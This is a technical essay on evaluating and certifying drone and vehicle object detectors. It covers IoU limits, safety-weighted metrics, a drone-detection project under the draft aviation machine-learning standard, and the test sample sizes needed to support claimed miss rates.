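Small position errors lower IoU sharply on small targets, so mAP@0.5–0.95 can be very low for a detector that works well. *ApneaEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring sleepers' breathing with a thermal camera, gives an IoU of 0.59 for a box of 9 by 6 pixels that is one pixel off both horizontally and vertically. A detector that found every such target with no false alarms, but always made that error, would pass at IoU thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55 and fail at the other eight, so it would score 0.2. Human annotators can easily be a pixel off too, so the error may be in the label. Lenhard and colleagues therefore also report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.25.

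*Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) reports that IoU varies more for small objects, so more boxes fall below the threshold by chance, even if a detector's boxes are good on average. This partly explains the low scores on small objects. The paper proposes a more lenient measure but acknowledges that it gives higher scores to less precise boxes.

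IoU also penalises errors of position more than errors of size. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a box 41% too wide and 41% too tall scores 0.5, and so does a box of the right size displaced by only 18% of its width and height. For a detector that only has to direct someone's attention, a more sensible test is whether the box points at the target. *EventRadar* (2026) uses a centre-hit rate for this purpose in long-range drone detection.

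### Weighting errors by their consequences

A looser matching rule still counts a missed car on a collision course the same as a missed car driving away. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight each object by how likely it is to affect a self-driving car. From the positions and velocities of both vehicles, they calculate the current distance d, the closest distance r at which the object will pass, and the time t until it does so. They assume that neither vehicle changes speed or direction. The user chooses limits D, R and T beyond which each quantity stops mattering. The weight for distance is then

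κ_d = 1 − (d/D)², or 0 if d is greater than D

and the weights for r and t have the same form. The three combine into one criticality between 0 and 1:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d) × (1 − κ_r) × (1 − κ_t)

With D = 30 metres, R = 20 metres and T = 8 seconds, a car 15 metres away that will pass within 10 metres in 4 seconds gets 0.75 for each part and 0.98 overall. A car 27 metres away and receding gets 0.19 overall. A detector that finds only one of these cars has a recall of 0.5 either way, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.84 if it finds the approaching car and 0.16 if it finds the receding one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight precision in a similar way, because falsely detecting a car just ahead can cause needless braking. They call the area under the weighted precision-recall curve critical average precision.

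The weighted recall can be perfect even when the detector misses an object, because it adds up the detector's own criticality estimates for the detected objects and divides by the true total. Suppose two cars each have a true criticality of 0.5, and the detector misses one but estimates the other's criticality at 1. The weighted recall is then 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. This could happen in practice, since a detected car without a velocity estimate automatically gets the maximum criticality. The weighted precision would drop to 0.5, so the two figures need to be read together.

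Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on 150 driving sequences from the nuScenes dataset, counting only cars, and tried 1,500 combinations of D, R and T. The weighted ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations when a box had to be within 0.5 metres of the car's true centre, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 metres away.

Weighting mostly reordered detectors that were nearly tied, so those counts make its effect look larger than it was. In one of the settings chosen for its large effect, the detector with the best AP (0.874) fell to fourth place. The new leader had an AP of 0.872, and the other two detectors that overtook the former leader did so by 0.0002 or less. At 0.5 metres, the two camera-only detectors stayed at the bottom in every setting. A different set of drives might reorder the nearly tied detectors again.

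Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a metric that they first presented at a conference in 2020. It starts from detection quality, which is the mean of two numbers. One is 1 minus the number of misses and false detections per real object, and the other is the average IoU of the matched boxes, with stricter demands on nearby objects. In outline:

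safety score = detection quality × collision factor × time factor

The collision factor depends on the worst crash that a missed object could cause, given the object's type, the impact speed and the braking distance. It is 0.9 for a crash with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. The time factor falls as the system takes longer to detect objects that are already too close. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects with no false alarms, but one of the four it missed was a cyclist in danger. The detector's precision was 1, its recall 0.56 and its safety score 0.

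Volk and colleagues compared three image detectors on real recordings from the KITTI dataset and on three simulated scenarios. Each cell gives the mAP first and the safety score second.

| Scenes | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
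| Rural road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN clearly beats YOLOv3 on mAP but scores slightly lower on safety. On the motorway, RRC has the lowest mAP and the highest safety score. It found only 4% of the objects there, but according to Volk and colleagues these included the ones most relevant to a collision. All three detectors still fall in the metric's lowest band on the motorway, "insufficient, high risk of fatality", so RRC is only the least bad of three unusable detectors there. RRC's safety score of 0.79 on the rural road is more surprising, because its recall there is only 0.14. That scenario contains just two objects, one of them too far away to matter, so the score may be fair for this road but offer little evidence about safety on a busier one.

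Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, revise the metric, partly because its time and collision factors overlap. Their inputs include the time to collision, the closest approach, the type of road user and the speed. An object's criticality c is about 0.99 if a collision is one second away, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Its severity comes from statistical models of real crashes. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the models give a 5% chance of death and an 80% chance of serious injury, which translates to a severity of 0.64. Multiplying criticality by severity gives a weight w for each missed object, and the worst cases count extra:

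object safety = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The paper sorts the weights in increasing order, which would give the factor of 16 to the least serious object. The intended order is presumably decreasing, since the paper's stated aim is to emphasise the worst case. A further formula combines this score with one for lane detection and gives a result closer to the lower of the two.

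Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accident scenarios with 4,995 images. In one scenario, a car approaches a junction and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, but object safety falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicles converge. Across all scenarios, mean recall was 0.95 and mean object safety was 0.70.

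Gamerdinger and colleagues used a statistical model of a sensor instead of real detectors, which let them produce dangerous misses on purpose. The experiment therefore shows that the score responds to such misses, but not that the safer of two products would score better. The researchers also acknowledge that ordinary and safety metrics agree in most scenarios.

### Do the weights have evidence behind them?

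A weighted score depends on its weights, which also need justification. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, for example, assume constant speed. Under that assumption, two cars travelling at the same velocity never get closer, so only the distance between them affects the score. With the distance parameter D set to 30 metres, a car 28 metres ahead on a motorway gets a criticality of 0.13. But at 30 metres per second, the following car covers that gap in less than a second, and the car ahead may brake.

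The severity scores of Volk and colleagues are no better supported. The researchers set the two ends of the scale by judgement and spaced the middle values evenly, partly to stop the final score from dropping too fast. The verbal labels are just as arbitrary. A score of 0.5 means "good, low probability of minor injuries" in the older metric but falls in the "bad" range in EPSM. Gamerdinger and colleagues interpreted the older metric's mean score of 0.51 on the simulated accidents as representing severe accidents.

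Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend that users derive D, R and T from their application's requirements before comparing detectors. They add that their analysis is not meant to prove any detector safe. Volk and colleagues similarly leave their thresholds adjustable, and Gamerdinger and colleagues replace the hand-set severities with crash data. These are reasonable partial answers, and the crash data is an improvement, but adjustable limits don't justify the shape of the curves or the rule for combining them. Ceccarelli and Montecchi also state that their weights are not probabilities, so a safety-weighted recall of 0.95 can't be used as a probability in a fault tree.

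Better evidence would show that detectors with higher scores cause fewer crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its own metric against collision rates in simulations where the car reacts to its detector's output. Plain recall needs the same scrutiny because it treats all misses as equally bad, but this assumption is easy to see, and testers can correct for it by reporting recall separately for the cases that matter.

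### A choice for a drone detector

Testers of an airport drone detector don't need a formula for criticality if they report recall by distance band, time to first detection, and false alarms per hour. They should choose the confidence threshold on separate data, then measure all three at that fixed threshold.

Distance bands should reflect how much warning people need. Ghosh and colleagues compared their system with an American standard that requires a drone to track other aircraft with at least 95% probability out to a certain range, which depends on the drone's speed and how sharply it can turn. Their recall was above 95% up to 700 metres. That was enough for two of the five configurations they list (one strictly needs 703 metres), but not for a slower drone that needs 1,222 metres. An overall recall of 0.46 would not show which configurations had enough range.

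Detectors don't always perform better at closer range. One of the rival detectors in *EventRadar* was highly accurate between 900 and 1,500 metres but had weaker recall between 700 and 800. The test data also has to include drones at the distances a claim covers. *Real-Time Drone Detection and Tracking With Visible, Thermal and Acoustic Sensors* (2020) offers 650 videos, many filmed at three Swedish airports, and sorts targets into distance bands. Its farthest drone is 200 metres away, so it cannot support any claim about drones at 750 metres.

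Time to first detection is the time from when the drone enters the watched area to the confirmed alert. The mean can be misleading. If nine drones trigger an alert after 8 seconds and a tenth after 45, the mean is 11.7 seconds, which would leave enough time to respond, but the tower has almost no time to respond to the tenth drone. The share of encounters with an alert before a deadline is more informative. Drones that never trigger an alert must be counted as late, not left out.

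False alarms should be counted per hour of operation, with each separate alert counted once. An hourly rate has an advantage over precision, which changes with how often real drones appear. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports 0.64 false detections per image, or about 77 a minute at two images a second, and notes that only a count of separate alerts would show what an operator experiences. Thresholds also need checking on site, because in the same paper a threshold chosen to give one false detection per image gave up to 3.08 at new locations.

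Detection rates and false-alarm rates should be read together. In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, requiring 16 successive images instead of 31 allowed earlier detection but produced 48 false alarms an hour instead of none. AIcrowd's final leaderboard lists both rates for every entry. The best entry detected 95.1% of encounters with 0.30 false alarms an hour, and another from the same entrant detected 91.3% with 0.23. These figures are consistent with a test of 103 encounters over about 13 hours, in which case the two entries differ by four encounters and one false alarm.

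The invented results below illustrate the choice for the imaginary airport from the previous section, where the drone flies at 20 metres per second and the system has 12 seconds to raise an alert. They describe one detector at two confidence thresholds.

| | Limit | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP@0.5 | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Recall, all distances | none | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Recall, 750–1,000 m | at least 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
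| Recall, 500–750 m | none | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recall, 250–500 m | none | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Recall, under 250 m | none | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with an alert within 12 s | at least 0.9975 | 0.998 | 0.970 |
| False alerts per hour | at most 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The mAP is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector raises its alerts in time but gives about five false ones a day. At 0.5, it gives about one false alert a day, but too many alerts come late, and the overall recall of 0.86 doesn't show the drop in the farthest band. Neither setting meets all the limits. Quoting the 0.998 from one column alongside the 0.04 from the other would be misleading, because the detector can't achieve both at the same threshold.

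## How did one drone-detection project turn its operating conditions into requirements?

The imaginary airport has limits on late and false alerts, but its developers would still have to turn a description of the site into training images and a working program. Belcaid and colleagues, from the company CS Group and the research institutes IRT Saint-Exupéry and ONERA, all in Toulouse, did most of this for a real system, the radar and camera whose processing chain the first section described. They wanted high reliability, so they followed part of the machine-learning standard that the aviation industry is drafting.

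### The draft standard

Two standards bodies are writing the document together, EUROCAE as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why the existing software standards are not enough. For example, testers of ordinary software check how much of the code their tests have run. They would learn almost nothing about a neural network this way, because a single image exercises all its neurons and so gives 100% coverage.

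Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from system requirements to code going down the left side and tests of larger and larger parts going up the right. The draft standard puts two Vs side by side to form a W. In the first V, developers write requirements for the "machine learning constituent" (the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs), collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the trained model on the hardware that will run it and verify that it still behaves as it did in training. An exact written description of the trained model connects the two Vs.

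The standard keeps the usual safety assessment of the whole system, but Belcaid and colleagues start from the conditions at the site. They call their process partial and publish neither a safety assessment nor an assurance level for the detector.

### From scenarios to pixels

The system has to detect objects that are at least half a metre in size at distances of up to 800 metres. Belcaid and colleagues divide this range into three areas, with A3 the farthest. An intruder that is already close leaves less time to react, so detection has to be faster and more reliable at close range.

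Domain experts then wrote operational scenarios, each specifying the environment, the scenery and the moving objects. In the published example, it is 2 pm on a clear winter day in Europe, and the system stands in a town with buildings under 15 metres high. A drone measuring 50 by 50 by 20 centimetres appears 450 metres away on the left of the image, where the sun also is, and flies straight towards the system at 1 metre per second. At that speed it would take seven and a half minutes to arrive, so other scenarios should include faster drones.

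The developers condensed the scenarios into the ODD. Besides the limits on drone type, size, hours and light, it lists urban, suburban and countryside surroundings. The developers say the experts should define a realistic distribution for all these elements, which would amount to an operational profile, but they don't publish one.

Developers must make sure that edge cases appear in training and testing, such as Belcaid and colleagues' example of a drone painted green to hide against grass. Outliers can instead be removed from the ODD. The project counts distant aeroplanes and helicopters, which are hard to tell from drones, as outliers, and the developers note that they can make them as rare as necessary by not installing the system near airports. This is a legitimate way to narrow a claim, but airports are among the places where drone detectors are most wanted. An airport that bought this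 one would need new evidence about how it handles distant aeroplanes and helicopters.

A network receives only pixels, so the developers also had to express the ODD as properties of images. European guidance offers limited help with this step, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Under the guidance, developers should trace the image-level conditions back to the system-level ones where applicable, but it doesn't explain how. (It also uses the term ODD only for the machine learning constituent and calls the system's conditions the "operational domain".) The pairs below are the most natural reading of the published lists.

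| Condition at the site | Required property of the images |
|---|---|
| Drones of 0.5 to 1 m, out to 800 m | Object size from 20 to 400 px², 95% of them from 20 to 100 px² |
| A drone can enter from any side | Position uniform across the image |
| Urban, suburban or countryside | Main background patterns longer than 20 pixels, from clear sky to grass |
| Sunny to slightly cloudy, 6 am to 10 pm | Mean brightness within a set range |

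The size requirement seems to have the wrong unit. An area of 100 px² is a box of 10 by 10 pixels, but Belcaid and colleagues check their data against a box of 100 by 100 pixels and conclude that it complies because almost 95% of the objects are smaller. They probably meant the length of a side, and the geometry supports this. With a fixed lens, an object's width in pixels is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. If a half-metre drone is 20 pixels wide at 800 metres, a one-metre drone is 400 pixels wide at 80 metres, so a range of 20 to 400 pixels covers most of an approach. If the figures are areas, the smallest drones are under 5 pixels wide and a one-metre drone is too large for the range once it is closer than about 360 metres, which would require a very different detector.

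Mean brightness is a poor measure of lighting conditions. An image with the sun in one corner and dark buildings below can have the same mean brightness as an image of an evenly grey sky, though a drone looks quite different in each. The published scenario has the sun in view, so images like the first could occur.

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make the link between operating conditions and requirements explicit. The paper, whose team includes researchers from the same two institutes, concerns a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The system-level ODD is a cone of approach positions, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and up to 4 degrees to either side, with limits on the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. From these ranges and the camera's focal length, standard projection formulas give the places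 where a runway can appear in the image. A reviewer can repeat that calculation, but would need to know the drone detector's lens to do the same for it.

Limits in the data can also force a change to the operating conditions. Cappi and colleagues chose an image generator that could not simulate bad weather, so they narrowed the system's ODD to clear daylight. They removed that restriction later, when they added a second generator. A team that narrows the ODD in this way has to tell whoever wrote the original claim, or the system will go into service with a claim that covers weather missing from its data.

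### Moving the drones off centre

Belcaid and colleagues began with images from private and public collections and found that 70% of the objects were in a very narrow area at the centre of the frame. This is probably because people who film a drone keep the camera on it. The developers feared that the network would learn to detect drones mainly in the middle and miss one just entering from the side.

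Their correction works as follows:

1. Take a 1920 by 1080 image and note where the drone is.
2. Place background images around it to make a larger picture.
3. Choose a random window of 640 by 640 pixels that contains the drone.
4. Cut out the window and save it with the drone's new coordinates.

The window's position is random, so the drone is equally likely to end up anywhere inside it. The drone's size in pixels does not change. In the published example, a drone at column 921 of 1,920, near the middle of the original image, moves to column 510 of 640, near the right edge of the window.

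The added backgrounds leave seams. When a drone is at the exact centre of the original image, about three in ten windows extend past the image's top or bottom edge and so include a seam. The developers also run the procedure on images without drones, which should help stop the network from treating a seam as a sign of a drone.

The project also made "mosaic" images by joining four samples of 320 by 320 pixels into one square, with slight changes in brightness and geometry. The mosaics widen the range of backgrounds and lighting, and rotated and mirrored copies show drones at more angles. Each augmented image contains zero to four drones. The final dataset is more than three times the size of the original.

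### Coverage or representativeness?

Cappi and colleagues use two definitions from aviation guidance that help in judging this dataset. A dataset is complete to the extent that it covers the ODD. It is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and matches each parameter's specified distribution.

The repositioned images are representative in this sense because their object positions are uniform, as the specification requires. But the specification may not match real use. The radar normally points the camera at the object, and Belcaid and colleagues deliberately ignore this pointing because they don't consider it reliable. If the radar works well, most drones in use will appear near the centre of the image, and the original, uneven data may have been closer to the operational profile. Uniform positions are a cautious choice for training, but in testing they give a recall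 averaged over positions that may be rare in practice.

There is another good reason to move the drones, which the developers do not mention. If the eight overlapping tiles for distant targets form two evenly spaced rows of four, a drone at the exact centre of the camera image falls in four tiles, only about 100 pixels from two edges of each. A network trained on centred drones would therefore be at a disadvantage even if the radar pointed the camera perfectly.

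The definition of representativeness also applies to only one parameter at a time. Suppose the specification requires half the images to show a town and half countryside, and half to be bright and half dim. A dataset could meet it even if every dim image showed countryside, and then nobody would have tested the detector on a drone over a town in dim light.

The value of an altered image as evidence depends on what the developers altered. Moving the window changes little except the drone's position, so those images are fairly good evidence about position, although a drone cut from the middle of a frame lacks the blur and distortion that a lens can produce at the edges. The developers also pasted drones onto new backgrounds, which is riskier. The light may come from the wrong side, the outline may be too sharp, and there may be no haze in front of the drone. The image can meet every requirement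 on size, position and brightness and still look unlike anything the camera will record. Such images show that the dataset covers the listed parameters, but not that it represents the site.

The runway project has the same gap. Cappi and colleagues write that developers need a rationale and a verification activity before accepting synthetic images, but their paper leaves both to future work. To check whether the training set is representative, they assume that the test set reflects the ODD and compare the two sets. This can reveal a mismatch between them, but not an error that they share.

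Augmented copies of an image also add no independent examples of drones. Belcaid and colleagues note that several images of one intrusion are dependent data, and give this as a reason it is hard to collect enough real footage. Cropping the same drone three ways has the same drawback. They also split the data into training, validation and test sets only after augmenting it, and they do not mention keeping all versions of an image in the same set. If they did not, some test images are near copies of training images, and the test would overstate how well the detector copes with new drones.

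The obvious remedy is to split the original recordings first, augment only the training part, and test on unaltered footage. The realism of the altered images then matters much less, because the test measures whether they improved detection. Lenhard and colleagues took this approach, training with synthetic weather and testing on real recordings.

### The network and its tiles

Belcaid and colleagues compared YOLOv3 with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The two were similarly accurate, but Faster R-CNN was too slow. They chose YOLOv3-tiny, a lighter version of YOLOv3, and replaced seven of its convolution layers to make it even lighter.

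A convolution layer slides small filters over its input and combines all the input channels at every position. The replacement, a depth-wise separable convolution, filters each channel separately and then combines the results. For a layer with 3 by 3 filters, 512 input channels and 1,024 output channels, this reduces the multiplications per position from about 4.7 million to 0.53 million. The time to process one tile fell by much less, from 26 to 20 milliseconds. The developers wanted to maintain detection performance, but they publish no before-and-after figures for it.

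The tiling depends on the area. In A1 and A2, where drones look large, the software cuts the camera image into three squares of 1080 by 1080 pixels and shrinks each to 640 by 640. In A3, it uses the eight full-resolution tiles, which overlap by about 30%, or roughly 200 pixels, so any drone smaller than that appears whole in at least one tile. The overlap helps because detectors tend to perform badly near the edges of their input, even when the whole object is visible.

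More tiles take more time, and the requirement is to detect and localise objects within 50 milliseconds. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers reduced the inference time to 15 milliseconds. Belcaid and colleagues call this the "total inference time", but it must be the time per tile, because they also call it a 25% improvement, which matches the drop from the 20 milliseconds they measured for one tile. They also tried processing the tiles in batches, but this brought no improvement.

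| | Three tiles (A1 and A2) | Eight tiles (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, 20 ms per tile | 60 ms | 160 ms |
| 16-bit, 15 ms per tile | 45 ms | 120 ms |

Only one of these four totals is under 50 milliseconds, and none includes the time to prepare the image or merge the boxes. The developers nevertheless state that both versions meet the latency requirement. That is true for a single tile, but they set the 50-millisecond limit for detection in area A3, which requires processing eight tiles.

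The delay would hardly affect an alert, since a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in 120 milliseconds, but it could matter more to someone steering an interceptor. The more serious problem for a dependability case is that the project compared a measurement of one tile with a requirement for the whole image. Tracing requirements should catch this kind of mistake.

### From the trained model to the running code

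Belcaid and colleagues trained the network in Keras, a software library, and ran it with Darknet, an open-source program that reviewers can inspect. To move the network from Keras to Darknet, they described its layers by hand in a text file and exported its learned parameters to a second file. These two files are the model description that connects the two Vs.

Darknet can generate ordinary C code for a processor, which is easy to trace because it closely resembles the description. In several tests, the code behaved much as the network had in Keras, but it was too slow. Replacing 32-bit floating-point numbers with 16-bit fixed-point ones halved the time for one layer, but this was still not enough. On the graphics chip, that layer took about 1.2 milliseconds, 7% of the original time.

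The fast version relied on cuBLAS, the chip maker's closed-source library for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a convolution. In the first layer, the network processes a 3 by 3 patch of pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, around each of the 409,600 pixels in a tile. The software arranges these patches as the columns of a large matrix and multiplies it by a 16 by 27 matrix with one row for each filter. In a late layer, the matrices are 1,024 by 4,608 and 4,608 by 400. The developers' own routine splits matrices into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, with 16 rows and columns per block for the early layers and 64 for the late ones.

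Belcaid and colleagues acknowledge that even this traceable routine can be traced only as far as the chip maker's drivers and hardware. They ran it only with 32-bit numbers, and at its slower speed eight tiles would presumably take more than 160 milliseconds. A dependability case can't combine the 15-millisecond program's speed with this routine's traceability, because they are different programs.

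Developers also need evidence that rounding in the 16-bit program has not changed what the network detects. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting a limit for each performance measure and checking how far the trained model is inside that limit. Developers use this margin to calculate how much the running program's outputs may differ from the trained model's. They then compare the two sets of outputs directly, which requires no labelled images.

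Valot and colleagues tried this on two networks for helicopters. One estimates an aircraft's weight, and its outputs were allowed to differ by at most 0.008. A standard 16-bit format stayed within 0.003 and passed. Another 16-bit format, which keeps fewer digits, was off by 0.02 and failed, so describing a program only as "16-bit" is not enough.

Neither network was a detector, but the paper explains how to apply the method to boxes by moving their corners in the worst direction and recalculating the score. Even small rounding errors can matter for small drones, because their IoU is sensitive to small changes in the box. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels square and the trained model's box is 9 pixels square, with one corner in common. If rounding can shrink the predicted box by another 2 pixels in both width and height, the IoU can fall from 0.81 to 0.49, which turns a hit into a miss at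 the usual threshold.

### The performance targets

The published targets are an accuracy of at least 90% in A1 and A2 and 80% in A3, with false-alarm and miss rates both below 20%. Belcaid and colleagues explain that they can't disclose precise requirements because of confidentiality, but they don't derive the figures they give from a safety objective, either by the method in the sign example or by any other. A reader can't tell whether a site could tolerate one missed drone in five, or whether the miss rate applies to images or to encounters.

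The stated reason for the limit on misses is also wrong. Belcaid and colleagues say the share of false negatives must stay below 20% to prevent false alarms and unnecessary interceptions. But a false negative is a missed drone, which triggers no interception. Limiting unnecessary interceptions requires a limit on false positives. This may be only a writing error, but together with the "non missed UAV rate" it means that testers, who have to work from the written requirements, could misread two of the main ones.

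The 20% false-alarm target is also unclear, because the developers don't say what it is a percentage of. If it means 20% of drone-free images, a system that processes an image every 120 milliseconds could produce 6,000 false boxes in an hour of drone-free operation and still meet the target. If it means 20% of detections, the system misses the target on any day when no drone comes and it raises even one false alarm, because all of that day's detections are false. "Accuracy" is just as unclear for a detector, since it normally includes correct rejections, and there is no natural way to count those in an image.

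Belcaid and colleagues publish no recall, precision or false-alarm figures for any of the three areas. They report that the two tiling schemes perform similarly but do not say how well either performs. Their paper is a valuable, detailed account of how to build such a detector, but a buyer could not use it as evidence that the detector works.

This is close to a concern the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has about the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks it focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

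### Where the rules stand

The standard the project followed is still a draft. Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2025, the target was June 2026 and the committee was still working through about 1,800 ballot comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026 as the target for the standard and mid-2027 for a companion document of worked use cases.

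The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will not apply to functions above assurance level C, and it leaves out information security. Leaving out security is a serious omission for drone detection, because some drone operators will try to defeat the detector.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own guidance, which it calls a concept paper. The second issue, dated March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight (EASA, 2026). A third issue, proposed in June 2026, adds advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A detector that alerts an operator would probably fall under the 2024 guidance, and one that launches an interceptor by itself under the proposed addition.

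Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular fields. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. The EU's rulemaking task includes aerodromes, so it may eventually lead to rules for learned systems on the ground at airports.

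In the meantime, regulators decide case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace agreed on the evidence for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, one step above the level for systems with no safety effect, and Collins chose it partly because its failure would do little harm.

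## How much test data does a claimed miss rate need?

Suppose a detector alerts its operator to the drone in each of 100 trial flights. Its measured miss rate is zero, but a detector with a true miss rate of 2% would also get through 100 flights without a miss about 13% of the time, so the trial can't rule out that rate. Statisticians therefore calculate an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest miss rate still compatible with the results.

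### Counting encounters

If a detector has no misses in n independent encounters, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate is about 3/n, or about 3% after 100 encounters. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 at the bound.

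The sign detector on the taxiing aircraft may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, a limit that comes from the aircraft's safety assessment. Setting 3/n equal to 0.0002 gives n = 15,000 encounters without a miss. The 95% confidence means that a detector worse than the limit would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular detector meets the limit is a different quantity, which also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

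Each miss makes the required test longer.

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 5 | 52,600 |
| 10 | 84,800 |

The shortest test is the hardest to pass. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss. It has a 77% chance of passing the longest test in the table, which allows ten misses. Testers have to choose a row before they start, because starting with 15,000 encounters and moving down a row whenever the detector misses a sign would give a bad detector several chances to pass.

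Collecting 15,000 encounters is feasible for the sign detector. At two signs per flight, it would take 7,500 flights, or about a year for ten aircraft that each fly twice a day. But aircraft on regular routes pass the same signs repeatedly, so those encounters might include only a few hundred different signs.

The imaginary airport's detector is allowed to miss 1 incursion in 400, and showing that it meets this limit takes 1,200 encounters without a miss. At 20 real incursions a year, collecting that many would take 60 years, so nearly all the evidence has to come from staged flights. Existing tests are much smaller. The winning entry in the Amazon and AIcrowd contest appears, from its published score, to have missed 5 of 103 encounters. If so, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%, twice the measured rate.

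### Where 26,393 images come from

Pai calculates a sample size for a different quantity, the sign detector's miss rate per image. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average measured on n independent samples differs from the true average by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|true − measured| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If δ is the largest acceptable value of that probability, then:

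n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The network's allowed miss rate for the sign is 0.124 in use and 0.1 in testing. Pai takes half of the difference as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ to 0.001. The number of test images needed is then ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²), or 7.601 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393.

Both inputs are debatable. Halving the difference adds a safety margin but quadruples the sample, because the tolerance is squared. The full difference of 0.024 would need only about 6,600 images. Pai picks 0.001 for δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the objective limits how often the warning fails in use, whereas δ limits the chance that the test gives a misleading result.

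The formula is also pessimistic, as Pai acknowledges. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution, so it must allow for the most variable case, a network that misses half of all images. Results vary much less when the miss rate is near 0.1. The normal approximation to the binomial, which Pai mentions as an alternative, gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and δ.

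Hoeffding's inequality requires too much test data to be useful in practice for rare failures. Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 2 in 10,000 would take 37 million encounters without a miss using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 15,000 using the exact calculation.

Pai also suggests using the formula to set the size of the training set. This needs more care, because the inequality applies to a network fixed before anyone drew the sample. Training adjusts the network to fit the training images, so a low error on them is partly due to that fitting. A valid bound for training data needs an extra term for all the other networks that training could have produced.

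### Images from one encounter

The 26,393 images have to be independent, and images of the same sign are not. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the number of interviews by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same encounter. With 12 images and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. The 26,393 images are then worth about 4,060 independent ones.

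Filming each encounter for longer, or with a faster camera, hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, 12 images of one sign are equivalent to 1.85 independent images, 100 are equivalent to 1.98, and the limit is 2. With 12 images per encounter, testers would need about 14,300 encounters to get the equivalent of 26,393 independent images, instead of the 2,200 they would need if the images were independent.

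The correction makes the bound on the per-image miss rate more realistic, but the safety objective limits missed signs, so testers still have to count encounters. Even if the system confirmed every sign in the 2,200 encounters that Pai's images came from, the upper bound would be 14 missed signs in 10,000, seven times the limit.

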